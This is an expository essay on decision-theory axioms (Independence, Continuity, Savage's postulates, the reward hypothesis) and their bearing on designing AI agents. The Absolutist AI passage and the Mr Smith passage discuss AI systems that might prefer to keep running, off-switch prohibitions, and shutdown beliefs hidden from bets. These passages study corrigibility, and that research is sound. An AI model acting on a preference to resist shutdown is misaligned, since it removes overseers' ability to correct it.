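AI alignment researchers have developed a more thorough form of resoluteness called updateless decision theory. An updateless agent follows the policy that would have been best according to its original probabilities, even if it never considered the situation beforehand. When offered the exploiter's deal, it compares the three plans, sees that refusing both offers is best, and keeps Y after a lucky roll. It also has no reason to avoid free information, because learning the roll won't change its policy.

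Scott Garrabrant appeals to this kind of choice in his work on geometric rationality, where he rejects Independence for the sake of fairness. In his example, a couple are deciding where to live. Alice prefers Atlanta and Bob prefers Boston, but Bob may also get a job in California. Suppose their utilities are as follows:

| | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 5 | 1 |
| Boston | 2 | 4 |
| California | 2 | 10 |

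Under Garrabrant's rule, we average each person's utility over the possible outcomes and then take the geometric mean of those averages. When two people count equally, this ranks options by the product of the two people's averages. Boston scores 8 and Atlanta 5, so they would choose Boston if California were impossible.

Now suppose Bob has an 80% chance of getting the job, in which case they will move to California. If they plan to move to Atlanta should he not get it, Alice averages 2.6 and Bob 8.2, for a product of 21.3. If they plan on Boston instead, the averages are 2 and 8.8, for a product of 17.6. They therefore plan on Atlanta, which violates Independence. Bob already has a good chance of getting what he wants, so it seems fair to favour Alice if he doesn't get the job.

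When it falls through, someone offers to let them move to Boston instead for a penny. They refuse because they are still following the policy that was fair to both at the start.

One objection is that "Atlanta after Bob had his chance" is a different outcome from moving to Atlanta, as with the mother's treat. If so, the couple may satisfy Independence. Another is that Bob could compensate Alice for moving to Boston, which might leave both better off, although Garrabrant assumes this is impossible. One might also regard the couple's rule as a way of settling a disagreement rather than a preference of any single agent. Garrabrant thinks the same reasoning can apply to one person with several conflicting preferences, but the demand for fairness is less compelling there, because satisfying one desire over another leaves nobody out.

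Wei Dai described a similar problem for AI systems that want to merge. Suppose one wants paperclips and another wants staples, and each succeeds only if at least 60% of the accessible universe becomes what it wants. A merged system that maximised the sum of their utilities would pursue whichever goal was more likely to succeed, so the system with the other goal would refuse to merge. Both might accept a successor that prefers tossing a coin between the goals to pursuing either one for certain, but that preference violates Independence. A simpler solution is to toss the coin first and then build an expected-utility maximiser with the winner's goal.

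The forum post *On The Independence Axiom* argues more generally that dropping Independence doesn't make agents exploitable. That is true of agents who stick to a policy, but Garrabrant's couple would pay the penny if they reconsidered their options after losing the California job. An updateless agent doesn't have to violate Independence, since it can rank its policies by expected utility. If it has some other reason to violate the axiom, updatelessness protects it from exploitation.

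### What a reward function assumes

Standard reinforcement learning builds separability into the goal. A program receives a number, called a reward, after each step and learns to maximise the expected total. According to Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis, we can describe all goals and purposes this way.

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, worked out which preferences fit this description. Their outcomes are trajectories, or sequences of steps. To the four axioms of expected utility they add memorylessness, which requires that a shared past never change the preference between two futures. If τ·L is the past τ followed by the lottery L over futures, then

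τ·L ≽ τ·M if and only if L ≽ M.

The four original axioms already give the agent a utility function u over trajectories. Now put a single step t in front of every future. By memorylessness, the agent ranks the futures as before, so u(t·L) and u(L) represent the same preferences. Two such functions can differ only in their zero point and unit, so there are numbers r(t) and m(t), with m(t) greater than zero, such that

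u(t·L) = r(t) + m(t)u(L).

The first number is the reward for the step, and the second is a multiplier on everything that follows. Ordinary total reward requires every multiplier to be 1, which takes a stronger axiom called Additivity. Additivity implies, for example, that an agent facing two equally likely futures doesn't care which of them begins with an extra step t. An agent for which t halves the value of whatever comes next would prefer to have t before the worse future. Such an agent is memoryless, but no ordinary sum of rewards represents its preferences.

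Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, use a different fifth axiom, Temporal γ-Indifference. For any two lotteries over histories, A and B, it requires

u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t)[u(A) − u(B)],

where γ(t) is a discount between 0 and 1. They express this without utilities, as indifference between two lotteries. One gives t·A with probability 1/(1 + γ(t)) and B otherwise, and the other gives t·B with the same probability and A otherwise. They prove that preferences obey all five axioms if and only if a reward function with such discounts represents them. If γ(t) is always 1, their axiom corresponds to Additivity. Memorylessness is more permissive because it also allows multipliers above 1.

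The theorem also applies when the preferences are the designer's rather than the program's, so the axioms limit which goals a designer can express as rewards. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that a reward function can't represent goals with incomparable values, because Completeness is one of the axioms.

Some attitudes to risk are excluded too. Suppose a program receives 0 or 1 at random and then chooses whether to collect another 0 or 1. Its designer values the average total minus four times the variance. Always collecting 1 gives an average of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25, so it is worth 0.5. Collecting the opposite of the first reward guarantees a total of 1, so it is worth 1, but the program has to remember the first reward to do it. Bowling and colleagues attribute this kind of failure to a violation of their fifth axiom and note that the designer can fix it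 by including the earlier reward in the description of the current state.

But the variance penalty also violates Independence, and extra memory doesn't fix that. The designer prefers a sure total of 1 to a sure total of 0, but prefers a sure 0 to a 50% chance of 1 and 0 otherwise, because that gamble is worth only 0.5 − 4 × 0.25 = −0.5.

Limits on averages cause a similar problem. Suppose a delivery robot should deliver as many parcels as it can while averaging no more than one scratch a day to the walls. Driving fast delivers 30 parcels and causes two scratches, and driving slowly delivers 10 and causes none. If those are its only options, it should drive slowly. But if it has a 50% chance of spending the day in the repair shop, it should plan to drive fast otherwise. That plan averages 15 parcels and one scratch, which is within the limit, while driving slowly would average only 5 parcels.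 Bowling and colleagues use a similar example to show that such goals can violate Independence.

If the robot applies the limit again after learning that it won't be repaired, it will switch to driving slowly. It would therefore give up a parcel in advance to avoid finding out. If its designer applies the limit to the whole policy, the robot can find out and still drive fast as planned.

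## Continuity: whether one value may outrank another absolutely

Completeness, Transitivity and Independence allow an agent to hold that no amount of one good makes up for the slightest loss of another, but Continuity forbids it. Under Continuity, someone who prefers two candy bars to one, and one to sudden death, must accept some chance of death to get the second bar. Any chance above zero is enough, so a person who would accept only one chance in a trillion trillion still satisfies the axiom. The forum post *VNM expected utility theory* describes Continuity as the theory's biggest shortcoming as a standard of rationality, but adds that it isn't very limiting.

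The usual reply to the candy example is that people take such risks all the time. Francis, in *Summary*, a short guide to a paper on tiny probabilities, remarks that it would be unreasonably timid to stay at home and run out of toilet paper because a car might kill you on the way to the shops. This is good evidence that few people give survival absolute priority, but it doesn't show that doing so would be irrational. Staying at home is also dangerous, so someone with that priority might still walk to the shops for the exercise. But she would make every choice by its effect on her chance of survival, and candy would matter to her only when two options were exactly equally safe.

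### A list of utilities in place of one number

No single utility function fits her preferences. If two bars have a higher utility than one, then as the risk of death shrinks towards zero, the expected utility of the gamble approaches the utility of two bars. When the risk is small enough, the gamble's expected utility exceeds the utility of one bar, and she would have to accept it.

In the 1950s, Melvin Hausner showed that if an agent's preferences satisfy the other axioms but not continuity, each outcome gets an ordered list of utilities instead of a single number. To compare two lotteries, we average each item on the list separately, then compare the first averages, and move on to the second only if the first are equal. This method is called lexicographic because dictionaries order words the same way.

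| | Chance of survival | Average number of bars |
|---|---|---|
| One bar for certain | 1 | 1 |
| Two bars, with a one-in-a-billion risk of death | 0.999999999 | 1.999999998 |

The first option gives her a better chance of survival, so she chooses it without comparing the second column. If both options carried the same risk, she would take the one with more candy.

These preferences satisfy the other three axioms. Any two lists can be compared, and the order has no cycles. Independence holds, as it does for agents with a set of utility functions, because mixing the same third lottery into both options doesn't change which item is the first to differ or which option that item favours. *A Study of Lexicographic Expected Utility* derives the tiers from the preferences by sorting the intervals between better and worse options into classes.

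### Two schemes that are almost money pumps

*Money-Pump Arguments* describes a scheme for each way of violating Continuity. The Lexi-Pessimist Pump works on people who treat one outcome as infinitely bad. Suppose the candy lover holds a lottery that gives her two bars with a tiny risk of death, and she values the second bar at more than ten cents. She prefers two bars minus ten cents to one bar, and one bar to two bars with any risk of death. By Transitivity, she will pay ten cents to remove the risk, whether it is one in a thousand or one in a trillion.

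The Lexi-Optimist Pump works on people who treat one outcome as infinitely good. Suppose a patient values a cure above any sum of money. For a dollar, an exploiter sells her a ticket with a one-in-a-trillion chance of the cure. If the cure would cost him $1 million to provide, the ticket costs him a ten-thousandth of a cent on average. He can make the chance as small as he likes and still charge a dollar.

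Neither scheme is a money pump, because the agent gets something for her money. The Principle of Unexploitability doesn't apply, since the patient had no chance of a cure to keep. If the ticket offered no chance, she would refuse it. Gustafsson therefore needs a further premise, the Principle of Limit Unexploitability, which rules out paying a fixed amount when the result is arbitrarily likely to be what one already had, minus the payment. He concedes that this premise may be less plausible than the original principle but still finds it compelling.

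A cleverer series of offers wouldn't help him. He mentions a rule called Stochastic Leximin, which picks the lottery with the smaller chance of the worst outcome and uses the next worst outcome only to break ties. This rule violates Continuity but satisfies the other three axioms, and no series of offers can lead its followers to a sure loss. An agent who satisfies those three axioms never wants to depart later from the plan she ranked highest at the start. Since walking away is one of the plans available to her, she won't end up with something worse than that.

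One might also object that if the cure is infinitely better than money, a dollar is a fair price for any chance of it. Gustafsson replies that the agent should then be willing to pay any finite amount, which seems fanatical. But he admits in a footnote that infinite differences in preference may justify such behaviour, and that his argument is compelling only for agents who have no rationally permitted infinite differences. The dispute about Continuity is over whether rationality permits such differences, so the two schemes do little to settle it.

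### Enormous prizes at tiny probabilities

Obeying Continuity doesn't protect an agent from fanaticism either. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, imagine a dying man with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers him a series of trades, each of which multiplies the number of years by ten and the probability of getting them by 0.999. After 50,000 trades, the man has a ticket for 10^50,000 years that works with a probability of less than one in 10²¹, and he dies that night.

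If he values every year equally and maximises expected utility, he should accept every trade, because each one multiplies the expected number of years by 9.99. Beckstead and Thomas show that the problem isn't confined to expected utility theory. Any way of evaluating such prospects must have at least one of three properties:

- Timidity: in some cases, no increase in a prize, however large, makes up for a slight decrease in its probability, however strictly we define "slight".
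- Recklessness: for any finite prize and any probability above zero, there is a finite prize so large that this chance of it is better than the first prize for certain.
- Non-transitivity: "better than" is not transitive.

The proof uses the devil's method. If a theory isn't timid, a large enough prize can always make up for a slight decrease in probability. Repeating this lowers the probability from certainty to any level we like, with each prospect better than the last. If the theory is also transitive, the final prospect is better than the first, which makes the theory reckless.

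For an expected-utility maximiser, recklessness means that utility has no upper bound. The caution that Buchak defends doesn't prevent recklessness, because under her theory a chance p of a prize y is worth r(p)u(y), which still grows without limit if u does.

A reckless agent who obeys Continuity for finite prizes will violate it once an infinite prize is possible. He prefers a one-in-a-trillion chance of some huge finite number of years to a century for certain. Living forever is better than that number of years, so he also prefers a one-in-a-trillion chance of living forever to the century. By the same argument, he prefers any nonzero chance of living forever to any finite lifespan for certain, just as the patient puts a cure above money. Beckstead and Thomas call this infinity obsession.

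Russell's *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism* (2021) formulates a similar view for bad outcomes as well as good ones: for every bad outcome, a tiny chance of some extreme disaster is worse.

### Lotteries with infinitely many outcomes

Unbounded utility also exposes an agent to a sure loss, which violating Continuity alone does not. In *Infinite Prospects*, Russell and Isaacs (2020) describe Lin, who values every dollar equally and owns a ticket for the St Petersburg game. A coin is tossed until it lands heads, and the ticket pays $2 if that happens on the first toss, $4 on the second, $8 on the third, and so on. If the game is limited to n tosses, it pays n dollars on average, so the full game is worth more to Lin than any finite sum, even though it is certain to pay a finite sum.

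Suppose a stranger has a ticket for a separate game of the same kind. He plans to visit Lin, tell her how her own game came out, and offer to swap tickets for $100. She can pay him $50 to stay away. If he comes, she will learn that her ticket is worth some sum, such as $16. Any such sum is worth less to her than an unplayed ticket minus $100, so she will swap whatever he tells her. Before she hears the result, though, the two tickets are equally good, and losing $50 is better than losing $100. So she pays $50 to keep a ticket that she could have kept for free by letting him come and refusing the swap. Unlike someone facing an endless series of trades, she has only two decisions to make, and she had a plan available that no other plan beats.

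Lin's trouble resembles that of the woman who would pay not to see a die roll, and Russell and Isaacs trace it to a similar cause. Her preferences satisfy Independence for mixtures of finitely many lotteries but violate Countable Independence, which extends it to infinitely many. Her ticket is a mixture of its possible prizes and also, trivially, a mixture of copies of itself. Each prize is worse than the ticket. If her preferences satisfied Countable Independence, the mixture of prizes would be worse than the mixture of copies, so the ticket would be worse than itself.

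Bounding utility is one way to remove the problem, because then no series of prizes can keep doubling in value. Russell and Isaacs describe another with the example of Maggie, who violates Continuity but satisfies Countable Independence. For her, a trip to the aquarium improves on staying home infinitely more than a trip to the park does. She therefore prefers a 10% chance of the aquarium and a 90% chance of staying home to a 9% chance of the aquarium and a 91% chance of the park.

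Their general result relies on a theorem in Russell's *Non-Archimedean Preferences Over Countable Lotteries* (2020). Complete and transitive preferences satisfy Countable Independence if and only if ordered lists of bounded utilities can represent them. The lists may be infinitely long, but they can't contain an endless series of ever higher tiers. So if we accept the usual arguments for Independence and extend them to infinite lotteries, they support limits on how fast value can grow within a tier, but they don't support Continuity.

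### What bounded utility costs

Under a bounded utility function, extra years of life add less and less utility as the total approaches a limit. Suppose n years have a utility of n/(n + 100), which never reaches 1. The dying man accepts five of the devil's trades and refuses the sixth, because a 99.5% chance of 100,000 years has an expected utility of 0.99402, compared with 0.99392 for a 99.4% chance of a million years. He avoids both the ruinous series of trades and Lin's problem while keeping all four axioms.

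The refusal is odd, since the sixth trade offers ten times as much life for a tenth of a percentage point of extra risk. Beckstead and Thomas find stranger consequences. Suppose ten billion happy years come extremely close to the limit, and a coin toss pays ten billion happy years on heads and an hour of misery on tails. The man would refuse to raise the prize to 10⁸⁰ years if that added one second to the misery. If the total good in the world has bounded value, then helping people in extreme poverty matters less when a great many happy people lived in remote galaxies long ago.

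Bounded utility doesn't even stop an agent from favoring long shots. Historians in a utopia might be unable to quite rule out a conspiracy theory on which the past was horrible. If the theory is false, the world's value is already close to the upper bound, and further benefits count for almost nothing. The agent may then prefer an act that helps a few people only if the theory is true to one that helps everyone if it is false.

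Russell and Isaacs add the philosopher Vann McGee's objection that if utility is bounded, we should give up a thousand years of bliss for a Snickers bar today, provided the bliss would start far enough in the future. They find this preference weird and are not sure what to think, although they consider the arguments for Countable Independence some of the strongest in decision theory.

These problems are serious for a theory of what is good. They matter less to someone designing a machine, who may prefer that it not pursue enormous prizes.

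### Absolute prohibitions in artificial agents

A designer might deliberately give an AI system preferences that violate Continuity. Barrington (2023), in *Absolutist AI*, proposes training AI systems with prohibitions that no amount of value can outweigh. If a system concludes that it should kill millions of people, it is far more likely to have the wrong goals than to have correctly worked out what we want, so a prohibition would probably improve its behaviour. Designers could also absolutely forbid a system to interfere with its off switch. They could then let it prefer to keep running, and would not have to make it exactly indifferent to being switched off, which is hard to do.

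Barrington models such a system with Hausner's ordered lists. Its first item measures how far an act upholds its duties, and its second measures everything else. The difficulty is risk, as a delivery program with an absolute duty not to kill illustrates:

| | Risk of killing someone | Parcels delivered |
|---|---|---|
| Plan 1 | 2 in a trillion | 1,000,000 |
| Plan 2 | 1 in a trillion | 1 |

The program chooses Plan 2. If it instead treated a killing as equivalent to losing ten billion parcels, the extra risk in Plan 1 would count as an expected loss of a hundredth of a parcel, and it would choose Plan 1. With a finite penalty, it would choose Plan 2 only if a killing counted as a loss of at least about 10¹⁸ parcels.

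Two real plans almost never carry exactly the same risk, so risk determines practically every choice and the number of parcels almost never matters. Estimation errors make this worse, because if the program's risk estimates are typically wrong by one in a million, a difference of one in a trillion between two plans is noise, yet the program will give up delivering a million parcels because of it.

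The limited precision of computers can create arbitrary ties. The largest standard 32-bit floating-point number below 1 is about 0.99999994. If the program stores the probability that nobody dies in this format, it rounds both plans to exactly 1 and delivers the million parcels. If it stores the probability that somebody dies, one in a trillion and two in a trillion remain different numbers, and it delivers one parcel. The two probabilities carry the same information, so the program's behaviour depends on a programmer's choice unrelated to safety.

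### Thresholds and rounding

The designer could deliberately set a threshold, such as telling the program to ignore any outcome with a probability below one in a million. But the program's behaviour would then depend on how finely it describes outcomes. If there is a 1% risk of killing someone in a crowd of 100,000, the risk to each person is one in ten million, so a program that listed each possible victim separately would ignore them all. The program would also ignore any risk below the threshold, whether it was a risk of killing one person or a billion.

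Barrington would round the expected violation instead of the probability. Suppose the program rounds the expected number of killings to the nearest millionth. It treats a risk of four in ten million of killing one person as zero, but the same risk of killing a billion people is an expected 400 deaths, which rounding leaves unchanged. The boundary remains a problem. A risk of 0.49 in a million of killing one person rounds down to zero and a risk of 0.51 in a million rounds up, so no benefit could justify going from the first to the second, an increase of one in fifty million.

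Small risks also add up. If the program takes a risk of four in ten million on three million occasions, the chance that it kills at least one person is about 70%, even if it follows its rule every time. Barrington suggests making the rounding stricter as the agent takes more risk. The program would then need a reliable record of its past risks, and a thousand copies of it would need a shared record.

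Rounding also violates Independence. In one of Barrington's cases, Ronnie is pointing a revolver at Amber, and one of its hundred chambers is loaded. If the loaded chamber is in position, pulling the trigger will kill her, but not pulling it will lead to many other deaths. If it isn't, pulling will only frighten her. Suppose a 1% risk of killing rounds to zero and the other deaths would number a thousand. Ronnie should then pull the trigger, since this prevents ten deaths on average and the duty doesn't apply. But if he knew the loaded chamber was in position, the duty would forbid him to pull, and if he knew it wasn't, he would have no reason to frighten her. This violates the sure-thing principle.

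Ronnie would therefore pay a dollar to stop someone from telling him which chamber is in position. He could run the same risk for free by listening and then pulling the trigger regardless, but in one case out of a hundred he would knowingly shoot Amber. Barrington's general answer to such arguments is that absolutists don't judge acts only by their outcomes. This is fair here, because a designer who wanted an absolute prohibition would probably rather lose the dollar. But the agent can be exploited in a way that an agent with unrounded lists can't.

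Barrington says in a footnote that, on plausible assumptions, an absolutist has to give up either the sure-thing principle or Transitivity. One method in reinforcement learning gives up Transitivity. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives each reward except the last a tolerance. The method keeps every policy whose first reward is within the tolerance of the best available, then picks among those by the second reward, and so on. Because it ignores small differences in the first reward but not large ones, its choices between pairs of policies can form a cycle, like those of the program that compared drafts for safety and helpfulness.

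A fixed threshold, above which all policies count as equally safe, removes the circle but makes learning harder. Most reinforcement learning relies on the Bellman equation, which calculates the value of a situation from the values of those that can follow it. According to Tercan and Prabhu (2024), in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, the equation doesn't apply to these tasks, so earlier methods had no theoretical guarantees, and some failed to reach the goal. For example, if total risk is limited, whether a program may take a dangerous shortcut depends on how much risk it has already run, so the value of its situation doesn't depend only on what can follow. Tercan and Prabhu propose fixes and a method that improves the whole policy directly.

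A designer can get most of what an absolute prohibition offers without violating any axiom, by combining a large finite penalty with a bounded utility for everything else. Suppose all the program's other goals together contribute between 0 and 1 to its utility, and each killing subtracts a million. No benefit can justify an extra risk of killing someone greater than one in a million, but the program weighs smaller risks against their benefits. It will not kill one person to save any number of others, if the deaths it fails to prevent count among its other goals. If the bound covers the program's whole period of operation, the extra killings it will accept over that period come to at most a millionth of a death on average, even if the risk is split into many small pieces.

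But the bound brings back the problem of the utopian historians. Suppose the program's utility for n parcels is n/(n + 1,000,000). After a billion deliveries, one more parcel is worth about a millionth as much as the first. If the program assigns a probability of more than one in a million to its records being false and its having delivered nothing, that possibility will affect its choices more than the next parcel will.

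## Savage's other postulates: deriving probability from preference

The delivery program needs a probability that its records are false, but there are no published odds for this. Savage's theory can derive such probabilities from an agent's preferences, using seven postulates, including the sure-thing principle.

### States, outcomes and acts

Savage separates what an agent is unsure of from what it cares about. A state settles all the facts the agent is unsure of, and an act assigns an outcome to every state. An event is a set of states. The walker's choice looks like this:

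| | Rain | No rain |
|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | dry, hands full | dry, hands full |
| Leave it at home | wet | dry, hands free |

Someone who takes an umbrella may think rain is likely or may just hate getting wet. To separate the two explanations, suppose we offer her a choice between £10 if it rains and £10 if it doesn't. The prize is the same, so if she picks the first bet, she presumably thinks rain is likelier. We can rank events from least to most likely in her view by offering her such a choice for every pair of events. Pawitan and Lee (2021), in *On rereading Savage*, point out that the method works even for a horse race that has already finished, as long as the bettor doesn't know who won.

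### The seven postulates

In plain words, the postulates are:

- P1: preferences between acts are complete and transitive.
- P2, the sure-thing principle: states in which two acts give the same outcome don't affect the preference between them.
- P3: the agent ranks outcomes in the same order given any event, except events in which it doesn't care what it gets.
- P4: the size of the prize doesn't affect which of two events the agent would rather bet on.
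- P5: the agent prefers at least one outcome to another.
- P6: if the agent prefers one act to another, we can divide the states into finitely many events, each so unlikely that changing the outcome of either act in that event alone would leave the preference as it was.
- P7: if one act is at least as good as every outcome that a second act might bring, it is at least as good as the second act.

*Savage for dummies and experts* (Abdellaoui and Wakker, 2020) treats the first five postulates as intuitive rules of preference. Anyone who maximises expected utility with one probability distribution and one utility function obeys them, unless she is indifferent to everything. P6 is a structural axiom, since someone can maximise expected utility and still violate it because there are too few states. Savage added P7, which reads like a rule of consistency, only to handle acts with infinitely many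 possible outcomes.

Hartmann (2020), in *Savage's P3 is Redundant*, proved that P3 follows from the other postulates, which had gone unnoticed for more than sixty years. Frahm and Hartmann (2023), in *Erratum to "Savage's P3 is Redundant"*, corrected the paper's wording of P5 and P6 and noted that the proof needs neither postulate. Harju, Liesiö and Virtanen (2023) showed that none of the other six is redundant.

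An example shows how P7 rules out violations of P3. Suppose someone prefers £10 to nothing overall, but would rather have nothing if it rains. She then prefers the act "nothing if it rains, £10 otherwise" to £10 for certain. But she finds £10 for certain at least as good as either outcome of that act, so P7 requires her to find it at least as good as the act itself, which contradicts her preference. Versions of the theory that leave out P7 still need P3.

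### Prizes whose value depends on the state

Someone who prefers ice cream to soup in general, but soup to ice cream on a cold day, seems to violate P3. As with Maurice's holidays, we can remove the problem by describing the outcomes more finely, treating ice cream on a hot day and ice cream on a cold day as different outcomes.

A harder case comes from a letter Robert Aumann wrote to Savage. Mr Smith's wife needs an operation that will either kill or cure her. In *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, Baccelli (2015) considers four ways her death might change what money is worth to Mr Smith. He maximises expected utility in all four.

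If her death would make him an ascetic who regards money as a burden, he prefers more money if she lives and less if she dies. This violates P3, but it isn't irrational.

If he would instead become more cautious, he may violate P4. Suppose he thinks she is as likely to live as to die, and that x pounds have a utility of x for him if she lives and √x if she dies. He can bet either that she dies, or that she lives and a ten-sided die shows 1 or 2, which has a probability of 10%.

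| Prize | Bet on her death | Bet on her living and the die showing 1 or 2 |
|---|---|---|
| £100 | 0.5 × 10 = 5 | 0.1 × 100 = 10 |
| £9 | 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 | 0.1 × 9 = 0.9 |

With a prize of £100, he bets as if the second event were likelier, although he thinks it is only one-fifth as likely as the first. With a prize of £9, he bets on the first event instead. Baccelli concludes that P4 requires a person's attitude to risk to be the same in every state. The postulate makes beliefs easier to measure, but we have no reason to call someone irrational for breaking it.

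### What bets leave open

The other two reactions are more troublesome for Savage because Mr Smith obeys all the postulates and his bets still misrepresent his beliefs. Suppose money would be worth half as much to him if his wife died, or equivalently, that it is worth twice as much if she lives. He thinks her chances are even. If an act pays x when she lives and y when she dies, its expected utility is

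½ × 2u(x) + ½ × u(y) = 3/2 × [⅔u(x) + ⅓u(y)].

The factor of 3/2 is the same for every act, so it doesn't affect his choices. He therefore chooses exactly like someone who thinks she has a two-in-three chance and values money equally in both cases.

The same trick works for any probabilities. Baccelli (2021), in *Expected Utility in 3D*, notes that if p(s) is the probability of a state in Savage's representation and q(s) is any other positive number,

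p(s)u(x) = q(s) × [p(s)/q(s)]u(x).

We can thus replace p with any distribution q that gives every state a positive probability, as long as we multiply the utilities in each state by p(s)/q(s). We could even say that all of Savage's agents consider every state equally likely and differ only in their utilities. Savage's theorem identifies a unique probability distribution only by assuming that the utility function is the same in every state. Stricter postulates about acts wouldn't help, because p with the original utilities and q with the rescaled ones fit exactly the same preferences.

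In the last variation, nothing would matter to Mr Smith if his wife died. He would give up nothing for a bet on her death, so he appears to think it impossible. The same problem arises with an artificial agent that cares only about what it achieves while running. We cannot infer how likely it thinks a shutdown is from bets that pay out after the shutdown.

Someone who only wants to predict an agent's choices can ignore this problem, but Mrs Smith can't if her husband is a surgeon and she wants his opinion of the operation. She could ask him what he would do if the chances were even. If a prize of £10 for success would then be as good as £20 for failure, she knows that money is worth half as much to him if she dies, and she can correct for that when she interprets his real bets. But his answer is about a hypothetical case, so she has to trust it. Baccelli argued in 2015 that any complete solution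 requires preferences that go beyond choices. In *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility* (2019), he reports the prevailing view that the problem is solvable only when agents can influence the events in question, but argues that it can be solved even when they can't.

### Dividing events finely

Suppose the walker can bet only on rain or on no rain. If she prefers to bet on rain, we learn only that she gives it a probability above one half. We can narrow this down by also offering bets on four tosses of a coin she considers fair, which have sixteen equally likely sequences. If she would rather bet on rain than on nine of the sequences, but would rather bet on ten of them than on rain, her probability of rain is between 56.25% and 62.5%. With ten tosses, we can place it within a tenth of a percentage point. P6 guarantees that we can always narrow the range further, so only one number fits.

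Without P6 or a similar condition, there may be no probabilities that agree with a ranking of events by likelihood. Gaifman and Liu (2018), in *A Simpler and More Realistic Subjective Decision Theory*, cite a ranking of events built from only five states that obeys the basic rules for "at least as likely as" but agrees with no assignment of probabilities.

A drawback of P6 is that it requires infinitely many states. If there were finitely many, one of the states the agent cares about would be the least likely. She would prefer a bet on that state to nothing, but adding the prize to "nothing" in any event she cares about would make it at least as good as the bet, so P6 would fail. Savage also required a structure of events so rich that there had to be as many states as there are real numbers. Gaifman and Liu prove that this requirement isn't necessary and that a countable infinity of states,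 as many as there are whole numbers, is enough.

P6 also rules out some of the preferences that Continuity rules out. The woman who would accept no risk of death for a second candy bar violates it, because replacing two bars with death in any event she considers possible reverses her preference for two bars over one. We should distinguish her violation from one that arises only because there are too few states, which isn't a fault in anyone's preferences. She violates P6 because she gives one value absolute priority, and whether that is irrational is the same question that is disputed under Continuity.

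A program with a fixed amount of memory violates P6 in the harmless way, because it can distinguish only finitely many events. Abdellaoui and Wakker replace P6 with two weaker conditions that some finite agents satisfy. The first rules out an infinite series of separate, equally likely events that the agent cares about. The second applies when improving an act's outcome throughout an event would change the act from worse than a rival to better. There must then be some part of that event where making the improvement would leave the agent indifferent between the two acts. Someone who bets on a fair die, with one prize for winning and one for losing, can satisfy both conditions. The walker can't if rain and no rain are her only states and she considers rain more likely, because no part of "rain" is exactly as likely as "no rain".

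Gaifman and Liu build their countable set of states by starting with a finite set and splitting states whenever P6 requires finer divisions. A program could imitate this by tossing another coin whenever it needed a closer comparison, until it ran out of memory. Its choices would then determine its probabilities only to within a narrow range. This would make its beliefs harder to measure, but it wouldn't make the program easier to exploit.

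### Acts with infinitely many outcomes

P7 mainly constrains agents like Lin, the owner of the St Petersburg ticket. Since she prefers an unplayed ticket minus $100 to any sum the game can pay, P7 requires her to find the ticket minus $100 at least as good as the ticket, which is absurd if she cares about money. Lin can't obey P7, and Pawitan and Lee state Savage's full theorem with a limit on utility.

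A program that can distinguish only finitely many outcomes never has this problem. Savage considered the argument that people don't have it either. If we measure lifespans in microseconds and rule out anything over a thousand years, there are only about 32 quadrillion possible lifespans. He rejected this reasoning because it would make infinite sets irrelevant to all applied mathematics. Gaifman and Liu reply that his theory's philosophical purpose is to explain what subjective probabilities are, and that to do this it only has to cover choices with finitely many options and outcomes. They therefore do without P7.

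### A good omelette from a rotten egg

P3 relates the agent's ranking of two outcomes in an event to her ranking of them overall. She ranks them overall by comparing an act that brings the first outcome in every state with one that brings the second in every state. Savage's theory therefore assumes that each outcome has such a constant act, although none of his postulates includes this assumption.

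One of Savage's own examples shows how strange this is. A cook has broken five good eggs into a bowl and is deciding whether to add a sixth, which may be rotten. If it is good, he can make a six-egg omelette. Savage's theory requires an act that produces a good six-egg omelette even if the sixth egg is rotten, and the cook must be able to rank this act against the ones he can really perform. Gaifman and Liu say that he can probably imagine this miracle, but he also has to treat it as seriously as everyday possibilities. Similarly, a traveller must have preferences about arriving by plane when her flight has been cancelled.

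The finer descriptions of outcomes that let preferences satisfy P3 also require more impossible acts. If "ice cream on a hot day" is an outcome, the theory requires an act that provides it even on a cold day. Coarser descriptions require fewer impossible acts, but they make people's preferences between outcomes more likely to depend on the state.

Gaifman and Liu reduce the assumption to two constant acts, one better than the other. Suppose one pays £10 whatever happens and the other pays nothing, with utilities of 1 and 0. Bets with these two outcomes reveal the agent's probabilities, as in the walker's case. The cook gives the sixth egg a 90% chance of being good. He is indifferent between getting the six-egg omelette if the egg is good and nothing otherwise, and getting £10 if some event occurs that has a 45% chance and can occur only if the egg is good. The omelette therefore has a utility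 of 0.45/0.90 = 0.5, and he never has to imagine making it with a rotten egg.

This is a clear improvement, and the restriction to acts with finitely many outcomes seems a minor limitation. But the problem of Mr Smith's bets remains. If £10 is worth more to the cook when the egg is good, the theory will still assign him the wrong probabilities, and hence assign the wrong utility to the omelette. Richard Jeffrey's theory avoids constant acts altogether by assigning utilities to propositions.

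### Small worlds

Savage wrote that it would be "utterly ridiculous" to apply his theory outside what he called a small world, where an agent can examine every contingency before she chooses. Many of his successors ignore this restriction. Binmore (2017) defends the restriction in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory* by asking why anyone should want to be consistent.

Savage's postulates require an agent's decisions to be consistent with one another, but don't require her beliefs to be accurate. Consistency isn't always worth a loss of accuracy. Physicists use both quantum theory and relativity, although the two conflict where they overlap, because each makes accurate predictions in its own field. According to Binmore, Savage valued consistency as a test of gut feelings. The agent asks what she would believe after every piece of news she might receive, and if the answers conflict, she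 revises her opinions until they agree.

Savage went through such a revision himself. He first made the usual choices in Allais's gambles, then noticed that they violated the sure-thing principle. He reversed his second choice and said he had corrected an error. Pawitan and Lee ask why he didn't reverse the first one, since the principle only requires the two choices to match. An agent can use the postulates to find a conflict between its preferences, but not to decide which preference to change.

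The test works only if the agent can complete it. Thirty yes-or-no questions have more than a billion combinations of answers. In a larger world, she will examine the events she considers likely and neglect the rest. Binmore argues that if one of the neglected events happens, as in the financial crisis of 2007–2008, she would be foolish to apply Bayes' rule to her old probabilities without thinking again.

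This is a convincing argument against the view that rational learning is always Bayesian updating, but a weaker one against the postulates as standards for preferences at a single time. An agent who hasn't finished checking her opinions will probably have inconsistent ones. Her lack of time excuses the inconsistency, but it doesn't give her a reason to keep it once she finds it.

### Discovering new possibilities

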